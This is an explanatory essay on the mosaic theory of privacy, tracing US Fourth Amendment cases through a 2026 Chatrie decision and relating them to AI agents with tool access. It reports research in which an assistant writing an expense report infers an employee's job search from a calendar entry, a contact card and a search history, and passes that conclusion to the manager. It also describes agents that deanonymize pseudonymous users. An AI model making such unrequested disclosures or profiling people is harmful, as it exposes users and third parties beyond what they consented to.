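# The mosaic theory of privacy and AI agents with broad tool access

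## What is the mosaic theory, and why do AI agents raise it?

The mosaic theory is the view in American law that courts should judge many acts of information gathering together, because the whole can invade a person's privacy even when no single part does. The name refers to tile mosaics, where the picture appears only when the tiles are seen together. Government lawyers first used the idea to keep intelligence records secret. Criminal defendants later used it against the police, mostly in cases about tracking people's movements. It is now relevant to AI because an AI assistant can read a person's mail, calendar, bank records and search history in one session, and can search the open web for information about anyone else.

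*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks a personal assistant built on a large language model to process the week's expenses. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on the bank statement and a matching lunch on the calendar. It also finds a contact card that identifies Jason M. as a recruiter at Competitor Corp, and a search for "non-compete validity" (a non-compete is a contract clause that bars an employee from leaving for a rival). The assistant combines these details and infers that the employee may be looking for a job with the competitor. It includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

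The scenario is hypothetical, and its facts are deliberately ordinary. A person may have lunch or be friends with a recruiter, and someone drafting a contract might well look up non-competes. Nobody tampered with the assistant, its instructions or its data. The employee asked for an expense report and got one that included an unnecessary sentence.

### The effect and the theory

The mosaic effect is the fact, independent of any law, that pieces of information reveal more together than separately. Qiao and colleagues define it for AI assistants by three conditions: the conclusion must be sensitive, such as an illness, a debt or a job search; no single source can be enough to support it; and some set of two or more sources must be enough. Whether sources are enough is a matter of judgment. The researchers use one language model to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion with high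 confidence, and a second to audit that decision. The answer also depends on what the reader already knows. A manager who has met Jason M. and knows what Jason does for a living could draw the conclusion from just a calendar entry with Jason's name on it.

The mosaic theory is a claim about how courts should decide whether the government has conducted a "search". Under the Fourth Amendment, a search is a government intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and it generally requires a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), describes the theory as a change of method. Judges used to assess each step of an investigation on its own, but under the theory they assess the whole sequence. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article on the same line of cases, instead defines the theory as the view that people can reasonably expect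 privacy in a certain amount of information even if they can expect none in its parts.

Accepting the mosaic effect does not require accepting the mosaic theory, though people easily move from one to the other. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the idea as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument for something. A judge can accept that 28 days of someone's movements reveal more than one trip does and still deny that the difference matters under the Constitution.

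### Origins in intelligence secrecy

The argument was first used to justify government secrecy. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA program that included research on brainwashing, and the names of their institutions. The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whose identities the agency's director could protect by statute. The institutions were not sources, but an observer who knew the project could often deduce who had done the research from the name of the institution. The Court therefore let the director withhold "superficially innocuous information". It added that judges, who do not see the whole picture, owe the director's decisions great deference.

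Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined "source" far too broadly. He would still have protected material that could lead an observer to a confidential source. The justices therefore agreed about the mosaic effect but disagreed about how much to trust an official who invokes it.

David Pozen made the same complaint in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), a note in the Yale Law Journal and the first detailed study of the theory. He found that federal agencies pressed the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He thought it essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify, and wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. An outsider cannot show that a document is harmless without knowing what an adversary might combine it with. Anyone who warns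 about AI and the mosaic effect faces the same demand to name the pieces and the conclusion they support. Qiao and colleagues' three conditions are useful because other people can check a claim that meets them.

The theory had previously been used in the government's favor, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, used it against the government in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010). The court cited *Sims* in ruling that the police had conducted a search by tracking a suspect's car around the clock for four weeks.

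### What an agent does

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a program or data source that the agent can call, such as a calendar, a mailbox or web search, and a tool return is the result of one call. The expense example has four tools and four returns. The model chooses each call based on its instructions and everything returned so far. The order is therefore not fixed in advance, and a lunch entry with a name in it can lead the agent to check the contact list.

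Everything the tools return ends up in the model's context window, the text it works from when it produces its next step. This makes it easy for the agent to combine information from different sources. A human analyst has to fetch two files and think to compare them, but the agent already has the restaurant charge and the search for "non-compete validity" in the same text, and can draw on both in whatever it writes next.

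A scope is the part of a permission that specifies which data an agent may reach and which actions it may take. For example, a scope may let the agent read the calendar but not change it. The employee may have had good reason to grant each of the four scopes, but none of them describes what the four sources reveal together. Persistent memory is a store of information that an agent keeps from one session to the next, so it can combine pieces it finds on different days. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, the privacy researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah (2025) reported tests on synthetic user profiles in which leakage grew from zero to 20% over 50 queries to a model.

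### What changes when an agent does the combining

Agents can matter here without being cleverer than people, because they make the search cheaper and faster. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used agents to find the real people behind pseudonymous online profiles. They say a skilled investigator would have recognized the same clues, but the agent did in minutes what could take a person hours, and each profile cost between $1 and $4. At $4 each, a company could run such a search on 200 employees for $800, while few companies would hire an investigator for each of them.

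An investigator also has to request each record, and each time somebody can refuse or ask why. An assistant already has access because the employee connected the bank account and the calendar earlier, probably for another task, and the connection stayed open.

The biggest difference from the older cases is that an AI agent can reach a sensitive conclusion without anyone wanting it. In *Sims*, a foreign intelligence service might have assembled the mosaic on purpose, and in the tracking cases the police were building a case against a suspect. In the expense example, the employee, the manager and the maker of the assistant all wanted an expense report. Qiao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training partly explains this behavior, because developers reward models for complete and helpful answers, and a report that explains the lunch looks more complete than one that merely lists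 it. In their tests, six models revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of tasks on average, but the researchers designed the tasks to make that possible, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in daily use.

### Three settings

Worries about agents and the mosaic effect cover three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Setting | Who combines | Who learns | Who is exposed |
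|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by an assistant | The user's own agent | Whoever receives the agent's output | The user |
| Profiling of a third person | An agent working for somebody else | The person who set the task | The subject of the file |
| Leakage through queries | An outsider who sees the agent's requests | The same outsider | The user or the user's employer |

In the expense report example, the assistant discloses information about Jason M. as well as the user. The manager now knows that Jason may be recruiting from the company, though Jason never gave the assistant any permissions. A person's mailbox and calendar contain information about many other people, and an agent that can read them can draw conclusions about those people too.

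An agent can profile a third person without access to anyone's accounts. Suppose the manager never receives the telltale report but hears a rumor, and tells an agent to find out whether the employee is leaving. The agent might work from public posts, a recently updated professional profile and the attendance list of an industry event. Lermen and colleagues consider darker uses, such as exposing the owner of an anonymous account or helping a stalker find a known victim's pseudonymous accounts. In these cases someone intends the result, so the drop in the time and money needed matters more than any accident of the model's training.

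An agent's search queries can each reveal a piece of private information, which an outsider can then combine. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. The eavesdropper, who might run the search service, a proxy server or a browser extension, sees only the web queries, in order, and not the documents, the model's reasoning or the final answer. In the paper's worked example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a firm called Lee's Market. The next query is about something else, but it contains the figure 15%, because the agent needed the answer to one question to ask the next. An outsider who reads the three queries together can work out that Lee's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, a figure from the company's own files.

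Gurung and colleagues grade such leaks by how much the eavesdropper achieves. The mildest is guessing what the agent was researching. Worse is answering a given question about the private documents, and worst is stating a true private fact without being prompted. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) extends the concern from company secrets to personal traits by examining what an observer can infer about a user from an agent's ordinary tool calls, without a malicious tool and without seeing the conversation.

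Intelligence agencies have long had this problem with their own staff. In *Sims*, the Court remarked that an adversary could learn from the CIA's inquiries. It gave the example of a subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone could buy. The subscription would need to be secret because it would reveal that the CIA read the journal.

### Practical obscurity and contextual integrity

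Two ideas about privacy help explain what people lose in these settings. The first is practical obscurity, the privacy people have because scattered public records are hard to find and connect. The government used the phrase in *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organization had asked the FBI for the criminal record, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged ties to organized crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that Medico could have almost no privacy interest in those. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. The Court reasoned that if the items had been freely available, the government would not have spent money compiling them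 and nobody would have needed to ask for them. The justices were interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, and they noted that privacy under the Constitution is a separate question.

An agent undoes this protection by compiling a similar summary from whatever sources are online, even if the FBI goes on withholding its rap sheet. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous internet users "no longer holds". The accounts they tested are limited support for so broad a claim, because many belonged to people who had openly linked them to their real names. The researchers removed those links before the test, but acknowledge that such people are easier to identify than most. Paper files in a county archive are also about as obscure as they were in 1989. Still, this kind of obscurity has only ever depended on how much work it takes to find and combine records, and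 it shrinks as that work gets easier, even if every record stays where it was.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows by the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it, regardless of how hard it is to find. Mireshghallah says that a medical record is not private in itself, and that what matters is who will see it and for what purpose. Mireshghallah's example is a product demonstration in which OpenAI staff had ChatGPT organize a Secret Santa. The model wrote an email that listed everyone's gifts and told people to keep them a surprise. The staff had properly given the model every fact in the email, and the mistake was sending them all to everybody.

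This theory fits the expense report better than practical obscurity does. Practical obscurity concerns public records that are hard to find, but the employee's search history was never public, and the assistant had permission to read it. The restaurant charge belongs in a report to the manager, but the search for "non-compete validity" does not. The job search is harder for the theory to handle because the employee never shared it with anyone. The assistant inferred it, so there is no original setting whose norms could apply. We can still judge the assistant's disclosure to the manager by what employees ordinarily expect a manager to learn from an expense report. By that standard, the assistant was wrong to pass the conclusion on, and would have been wrong even if every access scope had been set properly and the guess had been correct.

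## How did American courts come to count public facts together?

Until 2010, American judges followed what Kerr calls the sequential approach, assessing each step of a police investigation separately. In one of Kerr's examples, an officer in an apartment sees expensive stereo equipment, moves it to find the serial number and writes the number down. A court will decide separately whether moving the equipment was a search and whether writing down the number was a search.

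Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the main test for each step has been whether the person was trying to keep something private and whether society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court later decided that people could expect no privacy in two large areas, their movements in public and the information they give to companies.

### Public roads and company records

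The leading case on public movements is *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) described in *Carpenter v. United States*. Officers hid a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, in a container of chloroform that one of Knotts's associates then bought. They followed the car carrying it from Minneapolis to Knotts's cabin in Wisconsin, using the signal to help keep the car in view. The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows anyone who looks where the car is going and where it stops, and so can expect no privacy in those facts. But the justices wrote that different constitutional principles might apply if the police became able to watch any citizen 24 hours a day.

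Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, even if they gave it for one limited purpose. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators looking into tax evasion subpoenaed several months of Miller's checks, deposit slips and statements from his banks. The Court held that these records belonged to the banks, that checks are not confidential, and that bank employees saw the information in the ordinary course of business. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials on a landline. Smith had given those numbers to the phone company to place his calls, so in the Court's view he had taken the risk that the company would pass them to the police.

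The amount of information made no difference under either rule. A month of driving counted as many unprotected trips, and a year of bank statements as twelve unprotected statements. Police work depended on this, because officers usually establish probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for a warrant, by collecting facts that don't require one. Kerr notes that judges used to regard collecting facts this way as good police work.

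### A month of tracking

In 2004 a joint federal and local task force began investigating Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in Washington, for dealing cocaine. The agents obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep Jones drove, but it required them to install the device within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days the tracker recorded the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data helped connect Jones to a house where the police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge applied *Knotts* and excluded only the data from inside Jones's garage.

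The D.C. Circuit reversed Jones's conviction. In *USA v. Maynard*, named after Jones's co-defendant, Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2010) first held that the question *Knotts* had left open covered a month of continuous tracking. He then found that Jones had not in fact exposed the whole of his movements to the public, because the chance that any stranger would see all of them was practically zero. Ginsburg also rejected the argument that the whole was legally exposed because each part was, since the whole shows what a person does repeatedly, never does, and does in sequence, which the parts do not. A visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby supply store reveals much more. He cited the "rap sheet" decision of 1989 as precedent, although it was not a constitutional case.

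Kerr first applied the name "mosaic theory" to Fourth Amendment law that same day in *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) and three colleagues dissented, arguing that the decision contradicted *Knotts* and every other federal appeals court that had considered the question. The panel seemed to accept that Jones had no privacy in any single reading from the tracker, and Sentelle could not see how he could have privacy in all the readings together. The next year, in *United States v. Cuevas-Perez* (2011), a divided Seventh Circuit panel held that 60 hours of GPS tracking was not a search.

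### Two majorities in *Jones*

The Supreme Court reviewed *Maynard* as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about which act was the search. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, held that installing the tracker was a search because the agents had trespassed on a car to get information. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, one of Sentelle's fellow dissenters, had suggested this reasoning. It let the Court avoid deciding whether 28 days of tracking would be a search without a trespass.

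Justice Alito, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, did want to decide that question. Alito accepted *Knotts* for short-term tracking on public streets but considered longer tracking a search in most investigations, because people had always assumed that the police would not, and in practice could not, record every movement of a car for weeks. He did not say exactly when tracking becomes a search, but wrote that the police had surely reached that point before the four weeks were up. He also left open whether longer tracking would be a search when the police are investigating an extraordinary crime.

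Justice Sotomayor gave Scalia the fifth vote but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She would ask whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". Five justices had therefore accepted the privacy argument and five had accepted the trespass argument, with Sotomayor in both groups, but only the trespass argument became binding law. Scalia was skeptical of Alito's approach and asked how it would apply to two days of tracking a suspected dealer in stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist.

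Prosecutors could no longer rely on the GPS data, so they set out to retry Jones with four months of records showing which cell towers his phone had used. No one had trespassed to get these records, so Scalia's reasoning would not help a defendant. The Supreme Court later considered records of this kind in *Carpenter*.

### *Carpenter* and cell-site records

Phone companies make a time-stamped record each time a phone connects to a cell tower. In 2011 the police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit, and one of them identified 15 accomplices. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for the phone records of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter. They had to show only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to the investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause. One carrier produced 127 days of Carpenter's records,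 and a second produced two of the seven days prosecutors had requested. The government obtained 12,898 location points in total, about 101 a day.

Both of the older rules seemed to favor the government, since Carpenter had moved around in public and companies held the records. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Carpenter, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and said that a majority had already recognized this in *Jones*. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the Court's actual decision in *Jones* had rested on trespass.

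Roberts also declined to extend the third-party doctrine. *Miller* and *Smith* had depended partly on how much the records could reveal, and a log of a person's movements over several years reveals far more than a list of dialed numbers. Carpenter also had not shared the log in any ordinary sense, because a phone generates these records without its owner doing anything beyond switching it on, and people can hardly take part in modern life without one.

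The government argued that the records were too imprecise to matter, because they placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Roberts replied that the police could combine the records with other information to deduce where Carpenter had been, and that a search is still a search even if the police have to draw inferences from what they collect. This is the closest the opinion comes to describing a mosaic effect among different kinds of evidence.

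So by 2018 the Court had accepted the central claim of the mosaic theory for one kind of information, though the majority opinion never uses the word "mosaic". People can have a protected interest in the whole of their movements even if others could have seen the parts. The Court held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records is a search, but did not decide whether police could freely obtain records for a shorter period. It did not tell judges to add together different kinds of records or separate investigations. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force for bank records and dialed numbers, did not question the use of security cameras, and called its decision narrow.

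This left two ways to read the decision. Quantity may matter, so that a few hours of records would not be a search, or cell-site records may be protected in any amount, in which case seven days was simply enough to decide this case. Only the first reading is the mosaic theory in Kerr's sense, and the Court did not choose between the two readings until *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *Carpenter*, asked why the number was seven and not ten, three or one, and how the government could have searched five days of records that the second carrier never sent.

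Kennedy argued in dissent that purchase and phone records can reveal more than the location records the majority protected. What people buy and whom they call can show their income, their religious and political donations, and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, while Carpenter's records placed him somewhere within a dozen to several hundred city blocks. Kennedy meant this as a reason to protect neither kind of record, but it also shows how much revealing information *Carpenter* left unprotected. *Miller* would still apply if the police obtained the restaurant charge in the expense-report example from the employee's bank.

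### Kerr's four questions

Kerr wrote his critique after *Jones* and before *Carpenter*. He argued that courts should reject the mosaic theory, mainly because they would have to answer four sets of questions with little help from existing law: what standard defines a mosaic search, which acts to group together, what makes such a search reasonable, and what remedy applies when a search is unreasonable.

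The three opinions that favored the theory each used a different test. Ginsburg compared the surveillance with what a stranger might observe, Alito with what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor with what the government could learn at will. Kerr doubts that most people know what the police normally do, since much of what they believe comes from television. Under Alito's test, a popular series about detectives with advanced equipment could reduce everyone's constitutional protection by changing what they expect of the police. It is also unclear when a mosaic forms. The police might collect a great deal of data without combining it in one database, or combine it without analyzing it, and Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated only the collection.

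A court that finds a mosaic search must then decide what would have made it reasonable. The usual answer is a warrant, but a warrant has to describe the particular place to be searched, and a mosaic is revealing because it covers so many places. Kerr describes a magistrate judge who refused a warrant to locate a fugitive through GPS and cell-site data. The government had shown that the data would help find the fugitive, but the judge also required it to show that the fugitive's location was evidence of a crime. *Carpenter* later settled part of this question by holding that police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain cell-site records.

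Courts usually respond to an illegal search by keeping the evidence out of the trial. Suppose tracking becomes a search after seven days and the police track someone for ten. A judge could exclude the evidence from all ten days or only from the last three. If the tracker recorded the crime on day two, when the tracking was still lawful, it is unclear whether the jury should hear about it. Defendants can also object only to violations of their own rights. In a Michigan case that Kerr cites, three heroin traffickers shared three cars, and investigators tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. If all that tracking together was a search, it is unclear which of the three could object to it.

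### Two agencies, three days each

Judges could settle many of those problems by choosing a rule and applying it consistently. Grouping is harder because a judge must decide which acts belong together before comparing them with the standard, describing them in a warrant or excluding the resulting evidence from trial.

Kerr gives many examples of surveillance that is hard to count. If a tracker switches on for one hour a day over 28 days, that could count as 28 days of tracking or as 28 hours. The police might track a suspect for five days, give up, and return years later for three more. They might use GPS for six days, cell-site records for three and a team of officers for one, which could count as ten days or as six. State and federal investigators might each track the same person for five days when the limit is seven.

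A smaller version of the last example shows how much depends on how a court counts. Suppose a court rules that collecting five or more days of one person's location data is a search and that collecting less is not. If the city police and a federal agency each collect three days of data on someone, each is under the limit.

| Days taken by the two agencies | Counting each agency alone | Counting the different days covered | Adding the two totals |
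|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday; Thursday to Saturday | 3 and 3: no search | 6: search | 6: search |
| Monday to Wednesday; Wednesday to Friday | 3 and 3: no search | 5: search | 6: search |
| Monday to Wednesday, both | 3 and 3: no search | 3: no search | 6: search |

Counting each agency alone makes the limit easy to evade, because ten agencies taking three days each could cover a month without a search. Adding the totals gives an odd result in the last row, where the second agency collects only what the government already has. Counting different days seems the most sensible, but it creates a problem in the first row, where the fifth day is Friday, the federal agency's second day. If the federal agents do not know about the city's file, they cannot know that they need a warrant by Friday.

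The two agencies may also never share their data. Nobody would then have a six-day picture of the person, so the reason for counting the days together, which is what they reveal as a whole, would not apply. A court could rule that the search happens when the agencies combine their files. But then emailing a file to the other agency would be a search, even though each agency had obtained its part lawfully. Courts have not usually treated the later use of lawfully obtained information as a search.

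All of this assumes that both agencies collect the same kind of data. If one has three days of location data and the other has three months of bank statements, the two periods can't be meaningfully added together. Even with location data alone, the number of days is a poor measure of how much the combined facts reveal. Ginsburg's example of the gynecologist and the baby store needs only two trips, while a month of driving between home and the office might reveal almost nothing. A limit in days is easy to apply, but it is a rough substitute for judging which facts reveal something when combined.

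### The defenders' replies

Some defenders answer that judges exist to work out hard cases, and Kerr quotes one group of scholars to that effect. He also cites a brief in *Jones* in which Daniel Solove, Paul Ohm and other privacy scholars argued that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in Fourth Amendment law. Roberts gave Gorsuch a similar answer in *Carpenter*, saying that the Fourth Amendment depends on what is reasonable, so the Court did not have to write a complete code for new technology. That is a fair answer to the demand for an exact number of days, but it is less help to the federal agents on Friday, who need to know whether they are conducting a search before any judge has looked at the case.

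The law professor Christopher Slobogin drafted a model statute that sets different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, with cutoffs such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. Kerr responds that this is a proposal for legislation and does not explain how judges should apply the mosaic theory under the Constitution. A court is supposed to find a legal reason for a cutoff such as 48 hours, whereas a legislature can choose one simply because it needs a cutoff.

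The strongest defense of the theory is that surveillance used to be expensive. When the Court decided *Knotts*, the police could legally follow anyone, but following a car around the clock for a month was so difficult and expensive that they rarely did it. GPS removed the expense while the legal rule stayed the same, so people lost a protection they had always had in practice. Roberts made the same point about cell-site records, which the government can obtain at the click of a button and at almost no cost. The argument also explains why duration should matter. The police could always afford to follow someone for an afternoon but almost never for a month, so GPS adds far more to their power when the tracking is long. The argument does less to settle the two-agency case, since each agency could probably have afforded to follow the person for three days anyway.

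Kerr accepts the goal but objects to the method. He has argued that courts have long tightened Fourth Amendment rules when technology gives the police more power, and loosened them when it makes crimes harder to solve. If GPS has upset the balance, he thinks courts should overturn *Knotts* and treat all such tracking as a search from the start, as *Katz* did for the bugging of telephones. Kerr would leave other surveillance to legislatures, and points out that Congress passed laws protecting bank records and regulating pen registers after the Court declined to do so in *Miller* and *Smith*. He worries that a vague constitutional rule would make legislators less likely to act.

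Kerr's approach would solve the two-agency problem, because each agency would need a warrant on its first day. But it protects one kind of information at a time, so it cannot help when the police piece together a private fact from several kinds that remain unprotected. Bank statements and a list of dialed numbers could together reveal a pregnancy or a job search without any location data. A court would have to count the bank statements and the phone numbers together to call that a search, and neither *Jones* nor *Carpenter* explains how.

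## What does the Supreme Court's 2026 Chatrie decision leave of the theory?

*Carpenter* did not settle whether the police conduct a search when they obtain only a few hours of someone's phone location. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that they do, even for two hours. The Court's reasoning did not depend on combining pieces of information, so lawyers now disagree about whether the mosaic theory is still needed.

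### Two hours near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from a neighboring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could find out nothing more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a given area at a given time. Theirs covered a circle around the credit union with a 150-meter radius.

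The warrant went to Google, which ran a service called Location History. Once a user turned it on, the service logged the phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor the phone was on. That is about 720 readings a day, slightly more than the cell-site records in *Carpenter* contained for an average week.

Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users whose phones had been in the circle within half an hour before or after the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the circle. The police then picked three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

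The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that no search had happened, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on whether a search had happened.

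Six justices found that a search had occurred. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but based his reasoning on property. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Kavanaugh's vote is a little surprising because, as an appeals judge, he dissented when the D.C. Circuit let *Maynard* stand.

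The Court sent the rest of the case back to the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause and described the search precisely enough at each of the three steps. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that the second and third steps failed that test. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, and gave no criteria. According to Jackson, the officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Even the data on the nine showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

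Chatrie himself may gain nothing, because the Fourth Circuit can still admit the evidence under the good-faith exception. Google has moved Location History onto users' phones and told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But many other apps collect location data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it.

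### No grace period

The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much about anyone. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit, and they relied on *Knotts*, the beeper case. Kagan described this as a request for a "grace period" of some number of hours and gave several reasons for refusing it.

Even a short location record can be very revealing without being combined with others, if it shows a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer. Location History also lets the police pick a place first and then find out who was there, so they could ask for everyone who attended a political rally.

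More fundamentally, she wrote, the Court had never understood the Fourth Amendment's protections to start only once an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase from a 1922 case about government regulation of property. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has searched the house. The police also conducted a search in *Katz*, though they recorded only 18 minutes of telephone calls.

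Kagan also argued that a two-hour limit does little to restrain police who can choose any two hours from an "all-encompassing database". In her view, the threat to privacy is the government's ability to access all of a user's movements, which gives it a "virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which unseen guards can watch any inmate at any time. Because the police know in hindsight which hours they want, being able to request only those hours is more a convenience for them than a limit on their power.

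In a footnote, Kagan raised the difficulty of setting a time limit. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? If state and federal investigators were both on the case, would each get six hours? The second question is the two-agency problem again. The Court avoided it roughly as Kerr had proposed in 2012, by treating the very first request as a search, although it distinguished *Knotts* rather than overruling it. Kerr had nevertheless supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

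The government's lawyer conceded that following a phone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that an officer cannot know in advance what a request will turn up, so whether the request is a search cannot depend on its results.

### Is the theory finished?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the decision may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory. Courts had struggled to decide whether two days of data, for example, was too much. Now that obtaining two hours of data counts as a search, they will rarely need to decide. This seems right for phone location data. A defendant no longer has to show that the police collected enough to form a picture, and a judge no longer has to say when a picture forms or whose requests to count together.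 Kerr's question about what a warrant should contain remains, and lower courts have already begun to address it. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that warrants for tower dumps, which cover every phone that connected to a given cell tower, are unconstitutional.

But this reading covers only phone location. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental, and notes that the Court has never fully explained why acquiring location history is a search but acquiring bank records is not. Where the law doesn't protect a single piece of information, anyone who wants protection still has to base their argument on the accumulation of many pieces.

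A second reading starts from Kagan's remarks about the database. Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges* reports a lecture that Kerr gave in October 2026. He said courts had often asked how much the government learned, and that *Chatrie* shifted the focus to what the technology can do: "What matters is the capability of long-term surveillance." On this view, the Court still cares about the whole record of a person's movements, as it did in *Carpenter*, but no longer requires the police to have assembled that record. It is enough that they took some of the data from a database where the rest was available.

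Gorsuch's question helps to choose between these readings. He asked why it is a search to get an hour or two of Chatrie's movements from Google, but not to have an officer tail him for the same hour or two. The police might learn identical information either way, so what they learned can't explain the difference. The second reading can explain it, because the officer could have seen only what happened in front of him, while the police who went to Google could have asked for any hour and any place in the records.

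Still, the decision rests on more than reach. Kagan stated her rule on other grounds before adding that it made "all the more sense" for the database. She also relied on the facts that phones go into homes, where the Court has protected people even from beeper tracking, and that users treat Location History as a personal journal. Reach alone cannot be sufficient, because a bank's records cover nearly everything a customer buys and the police can ask for any month of them, yet under *Miller* the police need no warrant. The second reading explains more of the opinion than the first, but a lower court could faithfully apply *Chatrie* without adopting it.

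### Alito's list and Gorsuch's property

In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito still thought, as he had in *Jones*, that the length of the tracking matters. He wrote that two hours was "surely" too little to amount to the all-encompassing record that had worried the Court in *Carpenter*, and he would have kept the threshold at seven days. Of the justices who wrote in *Chatrie*, he was the most committed to measuring how much the police took.

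Alito also doubted that the majority could confine its rule to location. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. They do not under the third-party doctrine, which he thought *Chatrie* formally left unchanged. But those records can be about as revealing as location, and police in the past could not easily get them either. Bank cards may be as hard to live without as phones. In one footnote, he wondered which rule would govern location data from Apple Pay. In another, he observed that one company may now provide a person's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping, and has reason to combine the data.

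Kagan's opinion gives him some grounds for concern. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. She also wrote that people do not share private information with a company "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The holding covers only location, but searching the web and paying for lunch are also ordinary things to do on a phone, so this reasoning could reach much further. The UNC School of Government's commentary concludes that it casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

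Gorsuch would drop both the third-party doctrine and the reasonable-expectations test. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "papers, and effects", and he argued that "effects" meant personal property when the amendment was adopted. Google's agreement described Location History as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, a user who gives Google such data for certain purposes does not surrender it, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet does not surrender the car. Alito replied that Chatrie might own a file but could not own the historical fact that he was near the credit union, and that the police received only a summary of such facts.

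The property view protects a person's calendar from the first entry, no matter how little data is collected or how little it reveals, and it would firmly protect much of what an assistant reads. It does not protect a private fact that someone pieces together from records belonging to others, such as a city's photographs of passing cars.

### License plates

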